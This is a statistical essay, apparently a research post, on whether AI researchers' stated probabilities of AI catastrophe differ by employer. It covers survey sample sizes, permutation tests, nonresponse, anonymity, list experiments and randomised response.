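A survey that recorded only employer would show a gap of 12 points between the means, or 15 between the medians, even though moving a researcher from one organisation to the other would not change their beliefs. To reveal that employer has no effect, the survey would have to compare safety researchers at the company with safety researchers at the nonprofit, and do the same for the other researchers.

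The same arithmetic can hide an employer effect. Suppose half of a company's researchers work on safety and put the risk at 16%, while the other half put it at 4%. At a university, a quarter work on safety and put the risk at 25%, while the rest put it at 5%. Both means are 10%, although the company's staff give lower estimates than their university counterparts in both fields. Equal averages for industry and academia could hide a difference like this, but only if safety researchers were a much larger share of the sample than they probably were in the AI Impacts survey.

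Accounting for field of research changes the result in Bensinger's data. Among everyone who named an employer, the median answer to his second question was higher at OpenAI (26%) than at the two university centres, FHI and CHAI (15%). But five of the six OpenAI respondents said they did technical safety research, compared with five of the twelve at the university centres. Among those technical researchers, the median was lower at OpenAI (30%) than at the university centres (40%). These groups are too small to put much confidence in either order.

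The difference between safety research and other AI research doesn't explain why MIRI's estimates were higher. All five of its respondents were technical safety researchers, and their median was 70%, while the ten at OpenAI, FHI and CHAI who did the same kind of work had a median of 30%.

A finer division of AI research might explain the gap. Field borrows a distinction from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt between an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from the behaviour of existing systems, and a philosophy approach, which starts from thought experiments about very advanced ones. MIRI was known for the philosophy approach, while much of OpenAI's safety work in 2021 took the engineering approach. If the philosophy approach leads to higher estimates, MIRI's numbers could come from its kind of research rather than from MIRI as a workplace. But the more narrowly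 someone defines that kind of research, the fewer people outside MIRI do it, until there is nobody left to compare with MIRI's researchers.

Adjusting for field can also remove part of the employer's effect. If a company persuades an engineer that AI is dangerous and she therefore moves to its safety team, her employer has changed her estimate. But a comparison restricted to safety researchers would attribute her higher estimate to her field. A fair analysis would need data on what people believed and worked on before they joined, which none of these surveys collected.

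### The combinations that surveys leave out

Bensinger's survey fills part of the safety row of the table. Its respondents include five technical safety researchers from OpenAI and five from MIRI, plus three people from Open Philanthropy who worked on governance or strategy. It doesn't help fill the other row, because Bensinger wanted answers only from people who worked on long-term AI topics. Conjecture's internal survey adds one company, but Conjecture was founded to work on alignment.

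The AI Impacts survey probably includes hundreds of company researchers who don't work on safety. But Grace and colleagues' published comparison of industry with academia doesn't separate them from company safety researchers, and it has no column for nonprofits. Field separates safety researchers from the others but doesn't report where they worked.

The survey in *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) went to 92 experts from frontier labs, universities and civil society (including nonprofits), and 51 replied. It covered the relevant types of employer, but it asked what labs should do, not how likely a catastrophe was. On average, participants agreed with all 50 proposals, and 98% thought labs should assess a model's risks before deploying it. People who agree on that can still differ widely on the likelihood of catastrophe, since a 1% risk and a 50% risk are both good reasons to test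 a model first.

None of these surveys reports a probability for nonprofit researchers who don't work on safety as a group. These include some at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which has built its own language models. If their estimates were like those of ordinary company engineers, that would be good evidence that high nonprofit estimates come from safety work rather than from nonprofit employment.

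## Whether there are enough respondents to measure a gap

Even if two groups answer the same question and do the same kind of research, their averages will differ somewhat by chance, because a survey includes only some of the people in each group. With few respondents, chance can create a large gap or hide one. The calculations below are new unless credited to a source, and each appears with its assumptions.

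### The standard error of a gap

The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance causes in an estimate. For a difference between two groups' means, it is

SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where SD is the standard deviation of individual answers, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The formula assumes that both groups are random samples with the same spread, and that nobody's answer influences anyone else's.

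In the 2021 survey by Bensinger, five respondents named MIRI as their employer and 22 named another. If their answers vary as much as those to the most widely asked extinction question in the survey by Grace and colleagues, which had a standard deviation of 23 points, the standard error of the gap between the two groups is 23 × √(1/5 + 1/22), or about 11 points. A 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true gap in 95 out of 100 repeated surveys, extends about twice that far, or roughly 23 points, on either side of the measured gap.

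On Bensinger's second question, MIRI's mean was 80% and everyone else's was 28%. The interval around that 52-point gap runs from about 29 to 75 points, so the true gap could be near 30 points or near 70. The stand-in standard deviation comes from a different population, but it doesn't seem far off, since the ten answers from FHI have a standard deviation of about 19 points.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, the respondents from MIRI. If 2,200 people from other employers had replied instead of 22, the standard error would have fallen only from 11.4 points to 10.3. More replies from MIRI would have lowered it much further.

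### Skewed answers and the permutation test

Doubling the standard error to get an interval works if the means of repeated samples would form a bell curve. They roughly do when each group has hundreds of people, even if individual answers are lopsided, but they may not when a group has five.

Answers to this question are very lopsided. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5% among the 1,321 AI researchers, with the middle 90% of their answers running from 0% to 70%. A bell curve with the same mean and spread would put about a quarter of the answers below zero, which is impossible for a probability.

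About one researcher in twenty therefore answered 70% or more. A random group of five has a 23% chance of including at least one such person, whose answer can raise the group's mean by 13 points. A group without such a person will appear to agree on a low estimate, so an interval based on its own spread would be much too narrow.

A permutation test doesn't need a bell curve. It starts from the assumption that employer makes no difference, in which case the employer labels might as well have been handed out at random. For MIRI, it works like this:

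1. Calculate the gap between the mean of the five MIRI answers and the mean of the other 22.
2. Leave the 27 answers as they are, but give the five MIRI labels to randomly chosen people and calculate the gap again.
3. Repeat this for every possible set of five people, or for several thousand random ones, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one.

The five MIRI respondents gave the five highest answers to the second question. Of the 80,730 ways to choose five people out of 27, only that group gives such a large gap in that direction, so the probability of getting it by chance is 1 in 80,730. Multiplying by five, to allow for having searched all five employers for the one that stood out, still leaves the probability at about 1 in 16,000.

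This test also doesn't work with very small groups. Two people named CHAI or Berkeley, and six named OpenAI. There are 28 ways to choose two people out of eight, so even if both CHAI or Berkeley answers had been higher than every OpenAI answer, chance alone would produce that pattern one time in 28. Counting the opposite pattern as well raises the probability to one in 14, or 7%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Shuffling labels also doesn't correct for bias in who replied.

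Grace and colleagues used a different method, for skewed data, to compare the dates that their 2022 and 2023 respondents forecast. They dropped the highest and lowest answers in each group, then resampled the data to estimate the error. They found, for example, that forecasts for the automation of all jobs had moved about 38 years earlier, with an interval of 13 to 62 years. This method would suit a comparison of typical researchers in industry and academia. But it would discard the people who think catastrophe is likely, and readers will especially want to know whether industry or academia has more of them.

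### How many people a survey would need

A survey's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real gap of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of finding a significant difference when the groups don't differ.

An observed gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With n people in each group, the standard error is SD × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × (2.8 × SD ÷ gap)². The table again uses a standard deviation of 23 points.

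| True gap between means | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30 points | about 9 |
| 20 points | about 21 |
| 10 points | about 83 |
| 5 points | about 332 |
| 2 points | about 2,080 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people. The number needed also depends on the question's wording. Answers to the version about losing control of AI had a standard deviation of 26 points, so detecting a 10-point gap on that version would take about 106 people in each group instead of 83.

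The next table applies the same arithmetic to real groups, as if every survey had asked the AI Impacts question and got the same spread of answers. The last row also assumes that a quarter of the 1,321 respondents worked in industry, because the published reports don't give the number.

| Groups compared | Group sizes | Standard error | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI and other named employers (Bensinger) | 5 and 22 | 11.4 points | 32 points |
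| OpenAI and the two university centres (Bensinger) | 6 and 12 | 11.5 points | 32 points |
| Frontier AI companies and universities (Saeri and colleagues) | 9 and 102 | 8.0 points | 22 points |
| Five leading companies and other industry professionals (LEAP) | 20 and 56 | 6.0 points | 17 points |
| Industry and academia (Grace and colleagues) | 330 and 991 | 1.5 points | 4 points |

Small surveys can detect only enormous gaps, such as MIRI's. They provide almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's safety researchers differed from those at Oxford or Berkeley by 5 or 10 points, which would be an important difference.

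When a small survey finds a statistically significant gap, it often exaggerates the gap's size. Suppose the true gap between OpenAI and the university centres was 5 points. Only an observed gap of about 23 points or more would count as significant, so any significant result would overstate the true gap more than fourfold. The chance of getting such a result would be about 7%, and about one in nine of those results would show the wrong group with the higher estimate.

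The AI Impacts survey probably had enough respondents to detect a gap of 4 or 5 points between the means for industry and academia, but the published comparison gives only medians. The journal article by Grace and colleagues reports that most of the characteristics they checked had no statistically significant association with how good or bad respondents expected advanced AI to be. It doesn't give the size of the difference between sectors or an interval around it.

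### Nine people from frontier AI companies

Saeri and colleagues' study, published in June 2026, has the best employer categories of the larger expert studies. It recorded "frontier AI company" separately from "other company". Of its 272 experts, 227 gave the type of organisation they worked for.

| Type of organisation | Experts | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| University | 102 | 44.9% |
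| Other research organisation | 54 | 23.8% |
| Other company | 30 | 13.2% |
| Other organisation | 20 | 8.8% |
| Government | 12 | 5.3% |
| Frontier AI company | 9 | 4.0% |

Saeri and colleagues pooled everyone's answers and did not compare employers. With nine people from frontier companies, a comparison would have been of little use. For the risk they call "dangerous capabilities", which up to 120 experts rated, the mean probability of a catastrophe within five years was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. If nine people's answers had the same spread, the interval would extend about 17 points either way. (A catastrophe here could be a million deaths, far short of extinction.)

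Probably fewer than nine frontier company staff rated each risk, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems. For AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, the risk closest to most people's idea of P(doom), it was 125, or 46% of the panel. If frontier company staff were as likely as everyone else to claim that expertise, about four of them rated this risk. They may well have been more likely to claim it, but at most nine could have rated the risk, unless others left the employer question blank.

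The study's design also makes it harder to compare employers. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three such rounds between September and November 2025. Seeing the other answers can clear up misunderstandings, but it also makes the final answers depend on each other, and the standard-error formula assumes they are independent. An engineer at a frontier lab who started far from the panel may have moved towards it by November. The first-round answers would therefore be better for measuring an employer gap.

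A panel with the same mix of employers would need about 1,080 people who named their employer to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between frontier company staff and everyone else. That is nearly five times as many as this panel had. Recruiting more lab staff would require far fewer people than enlarging the whole panel. A comparison of two equal groups would need 83 people from the labs, about 7% of the lab employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July 2026.

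### Employers left blank

In the Delphi study, 45 of the 272 experts didn't give an employer, so staff at frontier companies made up anywhere from 3% of the panel (if none of the 45 worked at one) to 20% (if all did). The true share is presumably near the low end, but some people at labs may have had a reason not to disclose their employer.

Blank answers are a larger problem in Bensinger's survey, where 17 of the 44 respondents named no affiliation. Sixteen of the 17 answered the second question with a single number. Their median was 35%, and five of them answered 70% or more.

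If eight of the low answers came from MIRI and the five high ones from OpenAI, MIRI's mean would fall from 80% to 52% or less, OpenAI's would rise from 21% to 43% or more, and the gap would shrink from 59 points to 9 at most. If the five high answers came from MIRI instead, and none of the other blank answers did, all ten MIRI respondents would have given higher answers than anyone else in the survey, and the evidence that MIRI differed would be stronger.

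The first of these possibilities is far-fetched, because it requires calm people at MIRI and worried people at OpenAI to have hidden their employer while their more typical colleagues named it. It is slightly plausible, since colleagues can more easily identify someone in a published spreadsheet, even without a name, if that person's answer is unusual for their workplace. More likely, the people who left their employer blank worked at a mix of places, and the real gap was large but less clear-cut than the answers with a named employer suggest.

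### The people who never replied

The standard errors above all treat the respondents as random samples, which they weren't. Self-selection can matter more than chance. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a mean estimate 34 points higher than that of AI researchers, three times the standard error for the MIRI comparison. Self-selection was probably not the only cause of that difference.

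Assuming extreme answers in either direction from everyone who didn't reply shows how far nonresponse could skew the result. Among the 19 safety and strategy researchers whose answers tested Bensinger's 2017 prediction, 58% gave a probability above 10% on his first question. If 38% of the people invited from this group replied, as in the survey as a whole, then those who gave more than 10% make up 0.38 × 0.58, or 22%, of everyone invited from the group. The true share is 22% if none of the 62% who didn't reply would have given more than 10%, and 84% if all of them would have.

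Both extremes are implausible, since each requires every nonrespondent to fall on the same side of 10%. The range includes them because it is based only on the replies, with no assumption about how nonrespondents would have answered.

In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 10% or more. Thousands of people took part, but 85% of those invited did not. The share among everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from 6%, if none of the nonrespondents would have given that answer, to 91%, if all of them would have. The width of this range depends only on the response rate, so a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow it.

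In the worst case, the views of people who didn't reply could even reverse a gap between two employers. Suppose that 38% of the staff at each employer reply, and that 90% of respondents at the first give an estimate above 10%, compared with 20% at the second. The true share could be as low as 34% at the first employer and as high as 70% at the second. If fewer than half the staff at each employer reply, even a result of 100% against 0% can't rule out a reversal. At the 56% response rate that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett achieved in 2020, ruling it out would take a gap of more than 79 percentage points among respondents.

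Surveyors therefore have to look for evidence that nonrespondents resemble respondents. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent bias and then ran several checks for it. Besides paying people and keeping the invitations vague, they wrote to them in advance, invited questions and sent at least four reminders. But the invitations linked to earlier editions of the survey, so recipients who followed the links could have learned that it asked about extinction.

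The main check compared respondents with nonrespondents and showed that women, highly cited researchers and people in Asia were underrepresented, as well as industry researchers. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as invited researchers in general, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Seniority made little difference to the answers. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 59.0% of those with 1,000 or more citations and 56.3% of those with 10,000 or more. The share was somewhat lower, at 48.0%, among people who had spent at least twenty years in their field. This is decent evidence that a shortage of eminent researchers didn't inflate the overall result, but it relies on the assumption originally in doubt, that the eminent researchers who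 replied think like those who didn't.

Another check was whether enthusiasts had responded in disproportionate numbers. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so it is unlikely that most were committed to a cause. Many may still have had a milder interest, since the article's breakdown puts 1,113 people, or 40% of respondents, in the combined group who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of human-level AI. Other figures in that breakdown are hard to reconcile, so the 40% may be wrong.

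On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and even the most skipped question was answered by 90%. Few people could therefore have skipped the extinction question because they were less worried than those who answered. The 96% excludes the demographic questions, so it doesn't show how many people declined to say where they worked.

Bensinger had fewer ways to check. He compared MIRI's share of invitations with its share of replies. He also found similar response rates among people who received the survey in early May (about 30%) and those who received it nearly two weeks later (about 28%). These rates leave out anyone who replied without naming an employer. The similarity suggests that the later group's shorter deadline didn't lose many replies, but it isn't evidence about the views of people who never answered.

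The payment trial that Grace and colleagues ran could test more directly whether researchers who ignore surveys hold different views. The $50 offer raised the response rate, so some people who replied in the paid group would probably have ignored an unpaid survey. If the paid group's estimates matched those of people in the unpaid group who replied before they were also offered payment, that would suggest reluctant researchers think much like willing ones. Running the same experiment in a frontier lab and a university department could show whether nonresponse affects estimates differently at the two, although each trial group would need to be large enough to detect the difference.

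## Whether employer pressure can be separated from belief

Suppose a survey large enough to rule out chance asks everyone the same question, and staff at a frontier lab put the risk of catastrophe at 20% on average while university researchers put it at 10%. The lab may have attracted people who were already worried (sorting) or made its staff worried (influence). Or the two groups may privately agree, but university researchers feel less free to give a high number (reporting pressure). All three can happen at once, and some can widen the gap while others narrow it.

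### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what they predict about people who change jobs, and about what happens when the audience for an answer changes.

| | Sorting | Influence | Reporting pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joining | Future staff already differ from people who go elsewhere | No difference yet | No difference yet |
| After years of service | Each person's estimate stays where it was | Estimates drift towards the workplace's view | Stated estimates shift soon after joining, private ones don't |
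| After leaving | No change | Little change, or a slow drift back | Stated estimates return to the private ones |
| Anonymous or by name | Same answer | Same answer | Different answers |

This pattern is less clear in real workplaces. Sorting continues after hiring, so if less worried employees keep leaving a worried organisation, its average estimate rises each year even though nobody there changes their mind. Pressure on what people report can also continue after they leave, since a former employee may still hold shares, need a reference or have signed an exit agreement.

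In a single survey, each person answers once, while working for one employer and under one promise of confidentiality, so the 10-point gap above is consistent with every column of the table. Comparing newcomers with long-serving staff would not settle the question, because a lab that recruited idealists in 2019 and product engineers in 2026 would show a difference between them even if it had influenced neither. Surveyors could instead ask people what they believed before they joined, but people often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

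### What people said at different times

Even a series of statements by one person can be hard to interpret, as Jacob Coxon's show. He signed the mildly worded *Pacing the Frontier* statement under his own name in July 2026, while he worked at Anthropic. In September he resigned and accused his employers of gambling with people's lives. Leaving may have freed him to say what he already thought, but he may also have become more worried over the summer, or have left because he was worried, which would be sorting. Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks, Drake Thomas, Neel Nanda and Jason Wolfe also signed by name in July and spoke out in September, and they kept their jobs.

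*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offers a better model for measuring influence. It compared answers from the same 89 people before and after a lecture event at Harvard, and their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A change in who replied can't explain the rise, and the poll's anonymity should have limited pressure on what people reported. But the poll can't show whether the change lasted, and some people may have adjusted their second answer to suit the mood of the room.

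The 25 people affiliated with academia and the 64 others did not differ significantly in their starting estimates or in how much they changed them. With groups this small, the comparison could have missed a fairly large difference. Still, a study of employers would need the organisers' method, which matched each person's two answers without collecting identifying information.

### The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*

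The July statement is the largest public record of what frontier lab staff are willing to say. It warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development.

akrolsmir's copy of the list from 28 July has 1,134 signatories, a total that The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* also reported. Of these, 267 (about 24%) signed anonymously, with only their employer shown. Counting the anonymous entries by employer gives the following breakdown.

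| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| All | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

The list of signatories kept growing. The statement's own site, *Pacing the Frontier*, showed 1,171 on 29 July, and thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gave 1,224 the same day. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. An August newsletter, sunshinefm's *suddenly everyones discovered stationery*, gave the highest total, 1,350.

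Nearly a quarter of signatories withheld their names from a moderate request. Some of them presumably feared consequences, but it isn't obvious that they feared their employer. thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, yet 128 people at Anthropic stayed anonymous. They may have signed before they knew the company's position. They may also have wanted to avoid journalists or abuse from strangers, or worried about their immigration status. Google's higher share of anonymous signatories fits the report that Google DeepMind staff wanted release from their nondisclosure agreements. By the same reasoning, Meta's share should also be high unless its staff feel freer, but it is about the same as OpenAI's.

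The anonymous share of signatures also doesn't measure pressure, because it leaves out everyone who was too afraid to sign even anonymously. For example, two companies might each have 100 employees who support a letter. At the company with little pressure, 70 sign by name, 20 sign anonymously and 10 never get around to signing. At the company with heavy pressure, 8 sign by name, 2 sign anonymously and 90 are too afraid to sign. The anonymous share is 22% at the first company and 20% at the second.

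Signing rates don't separate belief from employer pressure. thezvi quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, freer to sign, or more likely to have been asked by colleagues collecting signatures. Some people may also feel pressure to sign when the chief executive and several co-founders have done so.

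A signature also isn't an estimate of risk, because the statement contains no probability, and people with a P(doom) of 1% or 80% could both want the option to slow down. Signatories' comments show how much their views differ. A data scientist at Meta wrote that the most likely outcomes are good, but that the risk of catastrophe is high enough to take seriously. An operations manager at Anthropic wrote that building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them is an "insane and suicidal thing to do". A research scientist at Google signed despite thinking that a badly planned attempt to slow AI could do more harm than good.

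The wording seems to have encouraged this range. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by thezvi, complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean models that break into other companies, while signatories could mean machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but thought this was right because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause. The statement is good evidence that over a thousand lab employees want governments to prepare, but it can't be used to calculate an average estimate for any lab.

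### Pressure from peers

People can shade their answers even when no company lawyer is involved. One respondent to the August 2020 survey felt uneasy about answering 65% when he expected colleagues to say 10%. He believed the survey was anonymous, but still worried about making himself or his community look weird. He answered honestly, but he had been less candid in conversation. After two talks with people he thought high numbers would put off, he noticed that he had unintentionally given unusually low chances of transformative AI within ten years.

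This is one person's memory, but it matters because he was answering a survey of people who study AI risk, where a high number should have been easiest to give. It also shows that pressure can change what people report without their consciously deciding to change it, so a promise of anonymity may do little for someone who has already lowered the number in his own mind.

The Center for AI Safety introduced its 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* with the remark that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. It didn't specify whether the difficulty came from peers, employers or the public, but it meant the statement to overcome that difficulty and open up discussion. If the statement did so, and if the 2026 letter did the same inside the labs, the pressure has changed over time. A rise in stated estimates since 2021 could then come partly from people feeling freer to give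 the numbers they already had.

One rough check on peer pressure is whether anonymous estimates are higher than public ones. One reader of Bensinger's 2021 results compared them with about fifteen earlier estimates, most of them from people at the same organisations, and found that the survey's figures ranked around fourth highest. This suggests that people were more candid when anonymous, but he also pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower figures than Bensinger's, which counts against that explanation. The questions differed too much for either comparison to be conclusive.

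### Anonymity in small organisations

Removing names protects people only if several others could have given the same answer. Bensinger's published data include each respondent's employer (where given), type of work and comments. Two respondents listed CHAI or Berkeley as their employer, so each could work out the other's answers by elimination. Even a summary reveals something about individuals at MIRI, because anyone who knows that a colleague replied and listed MIRI also knows that the colleague answered at least 66% to the second question.

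*Pacing the Frontier* has the same weakness. An anonymous signatory from Google could be any of thousands of people, but the list also includes one each from Mistral, Imbue and humans&, which are far smaller.

Surveyors have tried several ways to protect respondents, most of which limit what a survey can show about employers. Field told participants that he was collecting no personal information, which protects them well but makes it impossible to find the same people again after they change jobs. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* collected opinions in one form and names and affiliations in another. A surveyor who does this can compare employers only by asking about them again in the opinion form, using categories broad enough that nobody can be identified.

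Checking that respondents really work at a lab creates a further risk. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal to survey lab staff about a coordinated work stoppage, discusses how to confirm employment without alerting employers or tying answers to individuals. Its author concludes that there is no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. Exposure could be serious for staff in the United States on H-1B visas, who have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. They may have more reason than most to keep quiet, and are probably the least likely to answer a survey that requires them to trust a promise.

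### List experiments

Some survey methods hide each person's answer to a sensitive question, even from the surveyor. In a list experiment, the surveyor randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group gets a list of harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a conference paper this year" and "I have worked in more than one country". The other gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I think the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is above 10%". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with.

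If people given the short list agree with 2.1 statements on average and people given the long list agree with 2.5, the difference of 0.4 means that about 40% of people agree with the extra statement. Only people who agree with every statement on the long list, or with none, reveal their own view of the extra one. Surveyors therefore choose the harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them.

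As *Hidden Topics* (2026) explains, the method assumes that people count honestly and that the sensitive statement doesn't change how they answer the others. Either assumption can fail. A statement about human extinction stands out in a list about conference papers, and someone who wants to avoid being associated with it may report a number lower than their true count.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) describes a list experiment conducted in Kenya after the 2007 election. About as many people admitted to receiving money from politicians when asked directly as the list experiment implied. But the list experiment gave a clearly higher figure than the direct question for the number of people whose vote the money had influenced. Apparently people were willing to admit taking the money but reluctant to admit that it had affected their vote.

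### Randomised response

The randomised response technique, which dates to Warner's 1965 work, uses chance to conceal each respondent's true answer. In a simple version, each respondent privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they must say "yes" whatever they believe, and if it lands tails, they truthfully answer a question such as "Do you put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%?" A manager who sees a "yes" can't tell whether it reflects the respondent's belief or the coin toss.

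The surveyor can still work out the share of the group that believes it. Call the true share π and the share of "yes" answers λ. Half the group says "yes" because of the coin, and a fraction π of the other half says "yes" truthfully, so

λ = ½ + ½π, which gives π = 2λ − 1.

If 70 out of 100 people say "yes", λ is 0.7 and the estimate is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, or 40%. About 50 of the 70 said "yes" because of the coin flip, and the other 20 are 40% of the 50 people who answered truthfully.

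This privacy makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of λ is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or 4.6 points, and the formula doubles it to about 9. If 40 of 100 people answered "yes" to a direct question, the standard error would be about 5 points. The table also includes a list experiment, based on the average variability of the harmless items in the studies that Blair and colleagues collected.

| Method | Standard error with 100 people | People needed to match a direct question put to 100 |
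|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 5 points | 100 |
| Randomised response with a coin | 9 points | 350 |
| List experiment | 18 points | about 1,400 |

Randomised response also fails if people don't answer as the coin toss requires. Suppose 10 of the 50 people who toss heads can't bring themselves to say "yes" to a statement they reject. The number of "yes" answers falls from 70 to 60, and the estimate falls from 40% to 20%.

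The coin version has another flaw for comparing employers. It protects people who say "yes", but a "no" can only be a truthful answer. That is fine at a company where alarm is unwelcome. At a nonprofit founded to prevent extinction, however, "no" may be the embarrassing answer, and the method would expose the people who give it. Using a die instead fixes this. Respondents say "yes" on a one, "no" on a six, and tell the truth otherwise.

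No published survey of AI researchers appears to have used either method. The closest study is *Hidden Topics*, which gave list experiments to AI language models. Researchers can give a model the same list thousands of times and average out the noise, which they can't do with the staff of a lab.

### How much people usually hide

Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments on subjects such as vote buying, prejudice and support for authoritarian governments, and compared each with a direct question. They found that the bias in direct answers is typically smaller than 10 percentage points. Where researchers expected people to hide something, direct questions gave a figure 3.5 points lower on average than the list experiments, according to a later correction, *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. Where researchers expected people to claim too much, direct questions gave a figure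 about 12 points higher.

The bias varies widely around these averages, depending on the topic. Questions about racial and religious prejudice showed no clear bias, while support for authoritarian governments was about 14 points higher when people answered directly. List experiments also can't detect what people won't admit to themselves. An older meta-analysis that Blair and colleagues cite found that between 30% and 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their use.

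Nobody knows where P(doom) belongs in this range. Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport only when they have a person or group in mind, believe that this audience could learn or guess their answer, believe that it prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. The AI Impacts survey was anonymous and had thousands of respondents, so most of them probably didn't believe that anyone they had in mind could learn or guess their answers. Bensinger's respondents knew his views, so the only doubt is whether they expected bad consequences for giving a different answer, and any such consequences were presumably small. It isn't clear which answer an Anthropic employee would expect the company to prefer.

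If reporting pressure changes the answers of one person in ten, as the usual figures suggest, it can't explain the gap between MIRI and the other named employers, because their answers overlap too little. It could explain a smaller gap. If 10% of a company's staff hid a high estimate and 10% of a nonprofit's staff hid a low one, the share reporting estimates above some threshold would differ by 20 points between two groups with identical beliefs.

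A list experiment on the whole field would also be misleading if employers exert opposite pressures, because understatement by company staff and overstatement by nonprofit staff would cancel out, leaving an average bias close to zero. The surveyor would have to estimate the bias separately for each employer, and the method is weakest at such estimates. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 respondents, a list experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference exceeds 20 percentage points.

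For most surveys of AI researchers, a direct question with strong anonymity is therefore better than a list experiment. According to the corrected figures, the break-even point with 1,000 respondents is a bias of 5.6 points. If dishonest answers cause less bias than that, a list experiment adds more error through noise than it removes by reducing dishonesty.

### A survey that could separate the explanations

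A study could separate sorting, influence and reporting pressure by asking staff at labs, nonprofits and universities the same question every year, continuing to survey those who change employer, and randomly choosing who answers anonymously and who answers by name. The following results are invented, and cover people who were all at universities when the study began and gave their first answers anonymously.

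| Mean estimate | At the start | Three years later, anonymous | Three years later, by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who moved to a lab | 14% | 20% | 17% |
| People who stayed at a university | 10% | 12% | 12% |

In this example, a one-off survey with named answers in the third year would find a gap of 5 points. The panel data can be used to split that gap into three parts. The people who moved were 4 points more worried before they left, which is sorting. Their anonymous estimates then rose by 6 points while those of their former colleagues rose by 2, so influence adds another 4. Having to sign their answers lowered lab staff's estimates by 3 points but didn't lower academics', so reporting pressure subtracts 3. The real difference in belief is therefore 8 points, which reporting pressure reduces to 5 in the named survey.

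Only anonymity is assigned at random, so only the figure for reporting pressure is experimental evidence. The figure for influence depends on the assumption that people who moved would, had they stayed, have changed their minds as much as their colleagues did. That assumption fails for a researcher who takes a lab job because she is becoming more worried each month. Several rounds of answers from before the move would show whether her estimate was already rising. Following people who leave the labs would provide a second test, because if they had been under reporting pressure, their named answers should shift towards their anonymous ones.

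The named condition is the hardest part to run. If people drop out after learning that they must sign their answers, the two conditions no longer contain comparable people. The surveyors could ask everyone to agree to either condition before assigning them at random. Those who fear exposure most would refuse, so the study would probably understate the pressure, but the comparison among the rest would be fair. On the same assumptions as the earlier sample-size estimates, the study would need about 166 people in each of the four groups to detect a 10-point difference between two employers in the effect of anonymity.

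Existing surveys already do parts of this. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports on a 2019 survey that included people who had taken part in a 2016 survey of AI researchers, and it classifies respondents' workplaces from public information instead of asking them. The 2019 survey went to 3,030 people, counting both earlier participants and new ones, and 524 completed at least part of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel questions the same experts every month, though it would need many more lab staff and a record of job changes.

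People who move between types of employer will be the smallest group of respondents. If 5% of a panel of 2,000 moved each year, and 70% of those kept answering, the study would gain about 70 of them a year, split among several kinds of move. Researchers would therefore have to run it for years before they could learn much about influence, whereas the anonymity experiment could produce a result in its first round.
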